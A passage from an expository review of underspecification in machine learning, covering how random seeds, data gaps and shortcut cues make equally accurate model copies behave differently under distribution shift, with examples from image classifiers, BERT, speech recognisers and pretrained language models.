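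Mosbach and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to copies that fit the training data equally well but generalise differently. On RTE, much of it may instead be noise, because they scored the copies on only 278 sentence pairs. With 32.7% error, Jordan's rule predicts a standard deviation of √(0.327/556) ≈ 2.4 points from the test set's small size alone. Nobody has checked the rule's calibration assumption for these models, but 25 runs are too few to reliably distinguish the predicted 2.4 points from the observed 2.7.

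Jordan fine-tuned both sizes of BERT 1,000 times on MRPC, a paraphrase-recognition task. For BERT-base, the standard deviation between runs was 0.80 points on the test set, but its estimated true value was only 0.21. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation was real.

Completely failed fine-tunings don't explain the varied stress-test results that D'Amour and colleagues found with BERT-large. A failed copy would score about a third on the three-class MNLI task, and all of theirs scored above 83% on held-out data. These scores don't rule out a milder fine-tuning problem that affects how a model handles word order or gender associations but leaves its MNLI accuracy intact. That would still be underspecification, because the pipeline's own test would accept the affected copies, but a steadier training recipe might be enough to fix it. Repeating the stress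 tests with Mosbach and colleagues' recipe would help settle whether such a problem caused the variation.

Instability is a poor explanation of McCoy and colleagues' results. They used BERT-base, for which Mosbach and colleagues saw no instability.

### What a new seed changes

A new seed changes the starting weights, the order of the examples, and any random alterations to the examples, such as flipping a photograph. It can also change dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Hardware adds variation that no seed controls, because graphics processors can sum the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

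In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) varied these sources one at a time. They trained a 14-layer image network on CIFAR-10, with 100 runs for each row of the table.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy, in points | Test images on which two copies disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of examples | 0.25 | 10.6% |
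| Random crops and flips | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Hardware rounding | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Jordan's results suggest that much of the middle column is test-set noise, so the disagreements between copies are more informative. But calling the variation noise has limits, because any two copies give different answers for about one image in ten even though their average accuracy is nearly the same.

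For the last row, Summers and Dinneen changed a single bit in one starting weight. In their example, a value of −0.0066514308 could become −0.0066514313. One such change altered accuracy by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.3 after two and 10.4 after three. Both networks ended at about 90% accuracy but made different predictions. Training magnifies any small difference until the two runs differ about as much as runs with unrelated seeds. This is why the effects of separate sources of randomness don't add up, and why removing one source hardly reduces the variation between runs.

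After a one-bit change, linear classifiers followed almost the same training path and their final predictions were identical. Adding a single hidden layer was enough to make training unstable.

Jordan reproduced the main result, but only for long training. After 64 passes through the training data, varying the starting weights alone gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 when all sources of randomness varied. After one pass, any single source produced 25–40% less variance than all of them together.

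Summers and Dinneen could make the rounding repeatable, but doing so reduced speed by about 15%. Repeatable rounding lets a developer reproduce a particular copy of the model exactly, but it doesn't make that copy a better choice than the one a different graphics card would have produced.

Repeating a whole project would also change more than the seed. Bouthillier and colleagues measured several sources of variation in five tasks, including image classification, sentence classification and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. Changing the starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance as drawing a new sample of the data, and about as much as repeating the search for good training settings. An experiment that changes only the seed will therefore usually understate how much the results depend on arbitrary choices.

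### Retraining and resampling image generators

Image generators let researchers compare the two kinds of variation directly, because a trained generator produces different pictures each time it starts from new random noise. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained a generator 25 times and generated ten sets of pictures with each copy. They scored each set by its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. A lower FID is better.

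The average FID was 34.74. Scores for different sets of pictures from the same copy had a standard deviation of 0.137, while the copies' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.438. Each copy's average covers ten sets, so it contains very little sampling noise, and subtracting that noise only lowers the 0.438 to √(0.438² − 0.137²/10) ≈ 0.436. In this case most of the variation comes from training, the reverse of Jordan's result for classifiers on familiar data. Researchers who report error bars from one trained generator leave out this larger source of uncertainty.

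The two results are compatible because they concern different measures and different kinds of evaluation noise. The noise in Jordan's study comes from a limited set of labelled photographs. Dufour and colleagues scored 50,000 generated pictures at a time, generating new ones each time but keeping the real pictures fixed.

They also separated the sources of training variation. Varying only the random noise that this kind of training adds at every step gave a standard deviation of 0.336. Varying only the starting weights gave 0.294, and varying only the data order gave 0.221. When they fixed all three and left only hardware rounding to vary, the standard deviation was 0.047, less than the variation from redrawing pictures, although the copies' weights still differed by about 5–6% of their overall size. Small perturbations therefore don't always have the full effect that Summers and Dinneen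 found, at least when measured by FID.

FID scores a whole collection of pictures, and differences too small for a person to see can change it. The experiment shows that retraining changes the statistics of a generator's output, but not that a viewer would notice.

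## Whether the fault lies in the data, and whether added requirements cure it

Retraining with new seeds can only reveal failures that differ between copies of a model. Some failures are shared, as when all 100 copies of BERT classified nearly every false inference from a passive sentence as valid. On the structural view, shared failures are the norm because training settles on the easiest cue that works on the training data, so every copy learns the same shortcut and makes the same mistake. If that is right, retraining with new seeds won't produce a better copy.

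### Ink marks and collages

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* cites a study by Winkler and colleagues (2019) of a network that diagnosed skin lesions from photographs and relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had used the ink to mark lesions they judged cancerous. They may have known things a photograph doesn't show, such as how quickly a lesion had grown, so the ink carried information that the rest of the image lacked. The most accurate predictor for these photographs has to use the ink. In a clinic, the doctor would use the model to help decide whether a lesion is cancerous, so nobody would have marked it yet.

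Suppose half the lesions are cancerous, the look of the skin gives the right answer 85% of the time, and the ink gives it 90% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the ink is more likely to be right, so the best predictor follows the ink and scores 90% on the held-out test. Images in the clinic have no ink, so there it misses every cancer. A predictor that ignores the ink scores 85% both on the held-out test and in the clinic, so it does five points worse on the test, whatever the seed.

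The conflict is unavoidable here because the same photograph needs a different answer in each setting, and no single function can give both. In the training data, a lesion that looks cancerous and has no ink has only about a 39% chance of being cancerous, since a doctor examined it and left it unmarked. In the clinic, where no doctor has examined it yet, the chance is 85%.

Even when the training data contain no such conflict, training can produce the same mistake in every copy. *Predicting Is Not Understanding* demonstrates this with collages of four small pictures: a handwritten 0 or 1, a house number 0 or 1, a pullover or coat, and a car or truck. In every training collage, all four pictures matched the label, so a model could use any of them. The researchers tested the models on collages in which only one picture matched the label and the others were random.

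| Informative picture | Standard training | Eight models trained to differ, best one | Trained on collages with only this picture informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | 50% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Pullover or coat | about 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Car or truck | 50% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Standard training produced models that used a few pixels of the handwritten digit and ignored everything else. Researchers call this preference for the easiest predictive cue simplicity bias. One likely reason for it is that an easy cue removes the error that would drive further learning. With the usual loss for two classes, the size of each update is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the right answer. Once the digit alone gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the gap is 0.01, a fiftieth of what it was at 0.5, so training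 does little to make the model use the harder pictures.

Retrained copies of this network all fail alike, but that agreement can't establish that the data are at fault. It would suggest a structural failure, yet the data never favoured the digit over the other pictures. D'Amour and colleagues describe the cause in such cases as a gap in the data, a lack of training examples in which the cues disagree. They argue that this is common in perception tasks, where the relevant features alone often determine the answer with high certainty.

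The collages also show how a model that relies on an easy cue can get the higher held-out score. A model that used only the vehicles would get about 69% on held-out collages as well, because this small network classifies the vehicles poorly, and a developer comparing scores would reject it. A model that followed the digit when all four pictures agreed and the vehicle when they didn't could in principle score well on both tests, but there is no reason to expect standard training to produce one.

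### What good behaviour costs

The disagreement between the two views comes down to whether a well-behaved predictor with an equal held-out score exists. Let G be the set of predictors that meet some requirement, such as ignoring ink. The cost of the requirement is

cost = lowest risk of any predictor in G − r*.

If meeting a requirement lowers the held-out score by no more than the small margin ε, the near-optimal set contains a well-behaved predictor that the developer can choose. If the drop is larger, the developer has to accept a meaningfully lower score to meet the requirement. Ignoring the ink, for example, lowers the score by five points. Which case applies depends on the requirement and the kind of model, so a pipeline can be underspecified with respect to one requirement and structurally at odds with another.

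The gender tests on BERT give some evidence that a model can behave well without losing accuracy. On the pronoun task, the 100 copies all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation between their gender associations and employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.29. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that an accurate predictor doesn't need strong gender associations. However, no copy's correlation with employment statistics was close to zero, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing the association altogether would reduce accuracy.

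The kidney model would probably lose little accuracy by ignoring the time of day, since kidney injury was about equally common at all hours in the hospital records. But it may lose some, as D'Amour and colleagues note that kidney function varies over the day, which makes the time partly a medical signal.

The ink and the inverse correlations that Teney, Lin and colleagues found on tumour tissue are evidence that enforcing good behaviour can lower the held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues claim only that it "need not compromise" that score. That seems right, so someone has to measure how each requirement affects the score.

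### Building in what doctors know

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used records of 85,432 American prostate cancer patients diagnosed in 2004 and 2005 to predict who would be alive ten years after treatment. Their XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.77, but some of its behaviour made no medical sense. When the researchers raised the tumour stage for every test patient and changed nothing else, the average predicted chance of survival sometimes went up.

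The researchers surveyed five clinicians about how each feature should affect survival. From the answers, they chose nine features for which a higher value should never improve the forecast, including age, tumour stage and the level of PSA, a protein that doctors measure in the blood to detect prostate cancer. In symbols, if patients a and b differ only in one of these features and a has the higher value, the model must satisfy

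predicted survival(a) ≤ predicted survival(b).

XGBoost can enforce such a rule during training by rejecting any branch of a tree that would break it.

The constrained model also had an AUC of 0.77. To see whether this depended on the amount of data, Vallon and colleagues trained both models on random samples of 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 samples of each size. The constrained model did better with 100 or 200 patients, as we would expect when data are scarce and the rules are right. With larger samples, the two performed equally well, but their predictions for individual patients still differed.

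This is good evidence that the nine sensible rules did not measurably reduce performance on this task. It doesn't establish that the constrained model would do better in another country or decade, because the test patients came from the same database as the training patients. If the AUC barely responds to the rules, it also could not have exposed a mistaken one. The method relies on the clinicians being right, and it doesn't constrain how the model uses the other 14 features.

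A doctor may also recognize a bad prediction without being able to write down a rule. Vallon and colleagues showed six clinicians paired charts of how the two models had reached their predictions, covering 216 patients in all, and asked which looked better. The more the models differed in how they handled a patient, the more apparent the difference was to the clinicians. Developers might therefore be able to collect clinical preferences much as they collect people's preferences between two chatbot answers.

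### Training models to differ

When nobody can state the right rule in advance, a developer can instead produce models that use different cues and choose among them afterwards. The method in *Predicting Is Not Understanding* trains several models side by side with a penalty on similarity. For each training example x, it calculates the gradient ∇f(x), which records how strongly each input, such as a pixel, affects the output. For each pair of models, the penalty is

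cos²(angle between ∇f₁(x) and ∇f₂(x)).

The similarity between two models is 1 if they respond to the same changes in the input and 0 if their gradients are perpendicular. By itself, the penalty worked badly on the collages because models could satisfy it by each relying on a different few pixels. The researchers had to train far more than 32 models before any used something other than the handwritten digit. They added a second penalty that keeps each model sensitive only to the kinds of variation that occur in real images. With both penalties, four models were enough to cover all four pictures.

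On the tumour-tissue data, the researchers froze a trained network and retrained only its last step. With standard training, accuracy at the new test hospital was 68.4%, with a standard deviation across seeds of only 0.1 points. The best of 12 models trained to differ averaged 81.6%, or 82.5% after fine-tuning and combining models. Again, better solutions existed even though results barely varied across seeds. The frozen network had evidently computed useful features that standard training of the last step did not use.

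Those results are for the model that scored best on the test hospital, which the researchers picked using that hospital's labels. They call this "oracle" selection. A developer doesn't have all those labels, but the researchers suggest that a few could be enough. When they set aside 1% of the test hospital's patches, fewer than 1,000, accuracy on that sample had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest. But all the patches come from the same ten slides, so a small sample may predict accuracy on the hospital's next patients less well.

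*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposed a related method, DivDis, which trains models to disagree as much as possible on unfamiliar inputs. *Predicting Is Not Understanding* points out that DivDis trains only two models, too few to cover the four pictures in the collages.

### Why the held-out score can't make the choice

A developer can have a good model among the candidates and still not know which one it is. Two models that give the same answers on all familiar data get the same held-out score, however differently they behave elsewhere. The paper therefore concludes that developers can't use held-out performance to select a model for shifted data without further assumptions.

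Developers can fill the gap by assuming, for example, that the new data lie on one of the accuracy lines that Miller and colleagues found, that clinicians are right about tumour stage, or that a few labelled cases represent the rest. Data augmentation also assumes that certain changes to an image don't matter. Rotating the training photographs may help a model recognise flowers, but it can mislead one that reads traffic signs.

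*Predicting Is Not Understanding* allows that the held-out score may be a useful rule of thumb for choosing a model, because real data have some structure that carries over, though nobody yet knows where the rule stops working. It also warns that a high score on shifted data is no guarantee, because an underspecified pipeline can return a model that passes by accident and then fails when the data shift again.

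### How little one stress test says about another

One remedy is to train many copies of a model, run the stress tests on each and keep one that passes. This can work well for a single requirement. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, and a developer who tested them on HANS could have chosen the copy with 55% accuracy on the misleading overlap sentences over the one with 5%.

When there are many requirements, a developer has to train many copies to find one that meets them all. If a share p of copies passes each of k unrelated tests, then p^k of them pass every test, and the developer has to train about 1/p^k copies to get one. When half the copies pass each test, five tests take about 32 copies and ten take about 1,000. The number would be lower if the tests were related, because a copy that passed one would be likely to pass the others.

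D'Amour and colleagues checked how closely related such tests are. They ran the 100 copies of BERT from their inference experiment on HANS and on a suite of stress tests by Naik and others, which add spelling mistakes or irrelevant phrases such as "and true is true" to ordinary sentence pairs. Most of the tests come in two versions, one with the same genres of text as the training data and one with different genres. The table gives some of the rank correlations between the copies' accuracies.

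| Pair of stress tests | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Spelling errors, same genres and different genres | 0.8 |
| Antonyms, same genres and different genres | 0.8 |
| Negation and word overlap, same genres | 0.5 |
| Spelling errors, same genres, and numerical reasoning | 0.3 |
| Word overlap and HANS | 0.2 |
| Spelling errors, same genres, and HANS | −0.1 |
| Length mismatch and numerical reasoning | −0.2 |

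If a developer keeps the copy that scores best out of 100 on one test, and the scores are bell-shaped, that copy will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on that test. On a second test that has a correlation of 0.8 with the first, we would expect it to be about two standard deviations above average, ahead of 98% of the copies. With a correlation of 0.2, we would expect it to be half a standard deviation above average, ahead of about 69%. HANS and the "word overlap" test in the other suite have this lower correlation, even though both concern reliance on shared words.

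Measurement noise lowers correlations, but it can't explain these differences. If the spelling scores were mostly noise, the two versions of the spelling test wouldn't have a correlation of 0.8. Each correlation from 100 copies is uncertain by about 0.2 either way, and perhaps by more here because the copies come from only five checkpoints, so the small values in the table are hard to tell from zero.

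The evidence from images is weaker. Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50 and the 30 of BiT, the confidence interval for every correlation between performance on two kinds of image damage included zero. But with 50 copies, the interval would usually include zero even if the true correlation were 0.2. The experiment therefore rules out a close relationship but not a moderate one.

Even two tests of the same kind of change can favour different models. The tumour-tissue dataset has one unfamiliar hospital for choosing models and another for the final test. In *Predicting Is Not Understanding*, the model that did best at one was typically not the best at the other. A developer who tests models at one new hospital learns something about how they will perform at others, but not enough to choose the best model for the next hospital.

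### Averaging copies

Averaging avoids the choice altogether. Write the output of copy k as a part that all copies share plus a part that depends on the seed:

f_k(x) = s(x) + d_k(x).

If the seed-dependent parts are independent and average out to zero, the mean of n copies is s(x) plus a remainder with 1/n of the variance. Averaging therefore makes predictions steadier and removes mistakes that only some copies make. It doesn't change s(x), so a shared shortcut remains however many copies are added. This is presumably why simple ensembles "completely failed" on the collages, where every standard model used the handwritten digit.

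Averaging can make things worse when copies differ. Suppose each copy of the mushroom classifier has an independent 60% chance of following the cloth, and otherwise follows the gills, which is the better solution. In a vote, the majority follows the cloth with a probability of about 75% for 11 copies and about 98% for 101. If each copy had only a 40% chance of following the cloth, the majority would follow the gills with those same probabilities. An ensemble therefore helps when the better solution is also the more common one, and the developer usually doesn't know whether it is.

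Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, used averaging for a different purpose, to make explanations of predictions more consistent. A rejected credit applicant can receive different reasons for the decision depending on which of several equally accurate copies of a model is used. The researchers trained 1,000 small networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the starting weights, and compared which inputs mattered most to each prediction. Averages of several networks agreed more on these inputs than single networks did, with no loss of test accuracy.

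Averaging normally takes many networks to give consistent explanations, so Ley and colleagues also averaged in slightly altered versions of each trained network and networks from low-error paths between pairs of trained networks. Combining both techniques improved agreement between explanations by up to five times as much as plain averaging did with the same number of trained networks. An applicant benefits from getting the same reasons after each retraining, but those reasons can still be bad. If most of the networks rely on an unfair proxy, the ensemble will rely on it more consistently.

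### Adapting a model in use

Some methods change a model after deployment, using the new inputs themselves. Since these come without right answers, a common approach is to adjust some of the weights so that the model's predictions become more confident. It does this by lowering their entropy,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where each p is the probability the model gives to one class. With two classes, H is 0.69 for an even split and 0.06 for 99% against 1%. It is 0.06 whether the favoured class is right or wrong, so entropy leaves the outcome underspecified in the same way as the held-out score does.

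In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed this by adapting an image model to heavily blurred ImageNet photographs, one at a time, with five seeds.

| Seed | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 1 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 2 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 3 | 0.249 | 32.9% |
| 4 | 0.244 | 37.5% |

A developer who kept the run with the lowest entropy would have got the second-worst accuracy.

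Their remedy is to adapt several versions of the model together, with a penalty that pushes them apart, and average their predictions. Over 15 kinds of image damage, a vision transformer's mean accuracy was 29.9% without adaptation and 60.6% with ordinary adaptation. Averaging several adapted versions raised it to 62.2% without the penalty and 63.4% with the best form of the penalty, so averaging alone supplied more than half of the gain over ordinary adaptation. The gains were much larger for the blur in the table, where averaging raised accuracy from 38.4% to 47.2%, better than any of the five seeds, and adding the penalty raised it to 54.8%.

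The method can't prevent failure when every version of the model goes wrong together. In another test, Shamsi and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to foggy images while the mix of classes changed. The original model got 33.6% right. Ordinary adaptation reduced that to 1.0%, plain averaging to 1.4%, and two forms of the penalty to 1.9% and 4.3%. A user without labels could not have measured this drop in accuracy.

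### Looking inside for the rule a model follows

The remedies above use only a model's inputs and outputs. A developer could also examine the model's internal workings on familiar data and try to predict what it will do on unfamiliar data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried this with 270 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

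Each transformer read a string of up to 40 brackets and answered true or false. The training strings fitted two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to have an earlier opening bracket as its partner. In symbols, if o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n, then

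counting: o(n) = c(n);

nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

The string `(())` satisfies both the counting rule and the nesting rule, and `(()))` satisfies neither. The string `)(` satisfies only the counting rule, and the researchers left all such strings out of the training data. Every transformer reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in the training data. On the omitted strings, some models followed the counting rule, some the nesting rule and others a mixture.

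A small group of models answered unfamiliar strings according to the first symbol alone. That rule would have given many wrong answers on familiar strings, where the same models were almost perfect. Li and colleagues suspect that the models picked up the rule early in training and learned to suppress it only on familiar data. All of these models had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small.

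The choice of rule also complicates the idea that training always favours the simplest cue, because which rule is "simple" depends on the network as well as the data. One-layer models never learned nesting, while models with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on their settings and seed. Weight decay pushed two-layer models towards nesting and three-layer models towards counting.

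To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention heads, the components that determine how much weight a transformer gives to each earlier symbol. In some heads, the weights separated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Models that had at least one such head when processing familiar strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. The attention patterns improved predictions beyond those based on the number of layers and the other settings. The researchers found a similar relationship in 79 models that turned English statements into questions.

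The attention heads predicted a model's behaviour but didn't always cause it. Li and colleagues disabled the heads' patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly. As expected, this hurt performance on the nesting rule in models where a head consistently picked out the offending positions. But performance improved in models with a head that switched its focus depending on how the string ended, so that pattern had interfered with the nesting rule even though it was a sign that the model followed it.

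Disabling attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. An engineer who switched off a component and saw no change on the held-out test could easily be wrong to conclude that the component doesn't matter after deployment.

Li and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. They knew both candidate rules in advance and had hundreds of models to learn from when matching patterns to rules. The developer of a medical model usually has only a handful of copies and doesn't know which rules they might have learned.

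## Whether more data and larger pretrained models remove the problem

Stress tests and hand-written rules help only with behaviours that somebody has thought of. Developers would need fewer tests and rules if training on broader data ruled out the bad predictors. Many already rely on this to some extent by fine-tuning large pretrained models.

In the mushroom example, photographs with other backgrounds would lower the score of any predictor that relies on the cloth, removing it from the near-optimal set. Pretraining on a large share of the web should likewise rule out many shortcuts in language. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, describe the limiting case, in which language models that fitted the distribution of their training text perfectly would all give the same probabilities, whatever the seed.

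But a thousand more photographs from the same collector would not rule out a predictor that relies on the cloth, because the cloth would indicate the correct label in every one. A larger network can also represent more functions, which may add predictors to the near-optimal set. And people use a general-purpose model for more things, so its held-out test leaves more of the behaviour they care about unchecked. The earlier image experiments gave mixed evidence. Copies of the large BiT model disagreed less than copies of ResNet-50, but their disagreement grew by a larger factor on unusual photographs.

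### Six copies of a speech recogniser

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, tested a recent pretrained model, Granite-Speech-2B. It has an audio encoder, a language model with two billion parameters, or weights, and a projector between them that compresses the sound into the units the language model reads. The researchers fine-tuned the projector and a small set of add-on weights (a LoRA adapter) on 460 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading books aloud.

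Every run started from the same released weights, so the seed could change only the order of the recordings and the dropout. The released projector had also already been through roughly 90,000 hours of training. Ginjala and colleagues therefore expected the runs to vary less than they would if trained from scratch.

Word error rate is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number actually spoken. Across six random seeds, it varied by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers.

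The copy with the lowest error on LibriSpeech had the highest error on Common Voice, so a developer who chose by held-out score would have picked the copy that did worst there. This is weak evidence of an inverse relationship, because with six copies it would happen one time in six even if the two scores were unrelated.

Common Voice is also harder, which could widen the spread. To check, the researchers divided the standard deviation between seeds by the average error rate. This ratio was 1.1% on the clean LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% on a harder LibriSpeech set and 18.6% on Common Voice, so difficulty explains some of the increase but probably not most of it.

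### Which speakers the errors affect

The study's main question was whether retraining changes how unequally a recogniser treats different groups of speakers. The researchers used a dataset called Fair-Speech, which has labels for each speaker's ethnicity, gender, age, first language and socioeconomic status. One of their measures was

normalised gap = (highest group error − lowest group error) / overall error.

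If the error rate is 30% for the worst-served group, 15% for the best-served and 20% overall, the gap is 0.75.

Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group at every compression setting. Their error rate varied by 4.68 points across the six copies, each trained with a different seed, while the usual 95% interval for a single copy was 1.76 points wide. If the copies differed only because of test-set noise, the gap between the highest and lowest of the six rates would typically be about 1.1 points.

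Ginjala and colleagues judged the size of the seed effect by comparing it with the effect of a design choice, how strongly the projector compresses the sound. They trained nine models, one for each combination of three seeds and three compression settings, and split the variation in each measure into a part associated with the seed, a part associated with compression and a remainder. Some rows of the table use the ratio of the highest group error to the lowest instead of the gap.

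| Groups compared | Measure | Share due to seed | Share due to compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Gap | 85.3% | 8.3% |
| Ethnicity | Ratio | 53.2% | 40.6% |
| Accent (Common Voice) | Gap | 91.0% | 1.1% |
| First language | Ratio | 59.1% | 15.4% |
| Socioeconomic status | Ratio | 46.3% | 28.0% |
| Gender | Gap | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Age | Gap | 4.9% | 90.8% |

For the ethnicity gap, the remainder is only 6.4%, so each seed shifted the gap in much the same way at all three compression settings. Unrelated noise in each run would not produce that pattern. The researchers report a p-value of 0.009, obtained by shuffling the seed labels within each compression setting. But nine models allow only 36 distinct shuffles, so this test can't give a p-value below about 0.028 on those models alone. The reported value presumably includes more of their runs.

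They chose the ethnicity gap as their main measure before seeing any results, but planned to drop it if the seed effect turned out small, so the 85.3% is a somewhat favourable example. The seed doesn't dominate everywhere, since compression matters far more in the gender and age rows.

The researchers also checked for test-set noise directly. They enlarged the accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, which made the interval for the accent ratio nine times narrower. The standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. Noise of the kind Jordan found in image classifiers would have shrunk along with the interval.

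A seed that makes a speech recogniser worse for everyone can also change the gap between groups. This accounts for nearly all the variation in the accent ratio, which had a correlation of 0.94 with overall error. The ethnicity gap had a correlation of only 0.31 with overall error, and 81% of its variance across seeds remained after adjusting for overall error. With dropout switched off, 78% of the ethnicity gap's standard deviation remained, so the order of the recordings is the most likely main cause of its variation.

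### Twice the speech, and a larger model

Ginjala and colleagues then repeated the grid of runs with 960 hours of speech, adding 500 hours of more varied LibriSpeech recordings. The standard deviation between seeds was larger than that between compression settings on 23 of 30 measures at 460 hours, but on only six at 960 hours.

That count could fall because compression matters more, even if the seed matters as much as before. But the researchers also calculated how many seeds are needed to reliably detect a difference of 0.5 in the ethnicity ratio. That number fell from five to one, which implies that the standard deviation between seeds dropped from 0.28 to below 0.13. By that measure, at least, the larger and more varied dataset more than halved the seed effect.

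More speech of the same kind didn't help. When the researchers increased the clean recordings from 100 to 460 hours, the spread between seeds grew by a factor of 1.37. Training on the 460 hours three times instead of once also increased the spread. Both results fit the expectation that data reduce underspecification by including cases on which the candidate predictors differ. The researchers also tried to separate the effects of variety and quantity, but six runs were too few to do so.

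They also trained three copies of the eight-billion-parameter version. Word error rate varied by 0.06 points on familiar speech and 2.66 on Common Voice. Three runs tend to cover a narrower range than six. If the scores follow a bell curve, the Common Voice ranges correspond to standard deviations of about 1.6 points for the larger model and 3.4 for the smaller one. Three copies are too few to tell whether the larger model is steadier, but most of its variation still doesn't show up in its held-out score.

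Ginjala and colleagues list several limits. They studied one family of models in English, fine-tuned only part of each model, and used far less data than a commercial developer would. They also ran each combination in the grid only once, so they can't distinguish random error from cases where a seed matters more at one compression setting than another.

### Pretraining language models again

The five pretraining runs of BERT in the D'Amour study left lasting differences between the fine-tuned copies. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) released 25 copies of the smaller BERT-base, each pretrained with different starting weights and a different order of text. Pretraining each copy took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

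Most published findings about BERT came from a handful of public checkpoints. The MultiBERTs are 25 new checkpoints meant to help researchers tell whether a finding is specific to one checkpoint or holds for the training procedure in general. The original BERT scored higher than all 25 at spotting duplicate questions and lower than all of them at answering questions about a passage. Small differences in the training setup may explain part of this.

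Chatbots are built from a different kind of model, which predicts the next word. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 pretraining runs of such models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They describe language modelling as "largely stable" because models of the same size usually had similar accuracy and learned in similar stages.

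Individual answers were less stable. The researchers measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5%. Kappa had been higher early in training, about 0.7, possibly because all the models began with the same wrong default answers.

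Two of the ten largest models did clearly worse than the rest after sudden jumps in their training error. A developer would notice these failed runs on an ordinary test, so they aren't examples of underspecification. Measures of gender bias also varied a lot between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect the bias tests are unreliable.

Fehlauer and colleagues compared these models' next-word probabilities, using five copies of each size trained from different random seeds. The copies became more alike very early in training, when they had learned little more than how common each word is. They then grew apart as they began to use context, although every copy was getting better at prediction. Later the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest hardly did.

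After training, the copies agreed most closely on common words and grammatical words such as "the". On rare words, they disagreed more than they had before training. A good average can therefore hide large differences in contexts that the training text seldom covers. The increased disagreement doesn't mean that training made the predictions worse, since untrained models agree easily because they all give every word nearly the same probability.

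The largest published set of repeated pretraining runs appears to be in Madaan, Singh and colleagues' *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). They trained ten models with seven billion parameters on 210 billion tokens (words or parts of words), changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. The table compares the standard deviation between seeds with the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions. For the last column, their published 95% intervals have to be divided by 1.96 to put both measures on the same scale.

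| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from limited questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 6,511 | 29.1% | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.57 | 0.37 |

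Noise could produce the whole spread in the first three rows, so those models may not differ in ability at all. The seed has a real effect on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, but the models' MMLU scores were close to the 25% that guessing would give.

These small spreads are reassuring about average accuracy, but they provide very little evidence about underspecification, because none of the 13 benchmarks was designed as a stress test and all ten runs used the data in the same order.

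In smaller models, benchmark results can vary widely between training runs even when the loss that pretraining minimises barely changes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of only about 0.008 in held-out loss across five runs of a 300-million-parameter model. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, although HellaSwag results and the models' ability to predict Wikipedia text stayed fairly stable. Benchmark accuracy still varied when only the starting weights changed.

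### Skills that some seeds learn and others miss

When copies of a model differ little in average accuracy, they may be alike, or some may have a few skills that others lack. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, looked for such skills by training 80 copies of a model in each setting.

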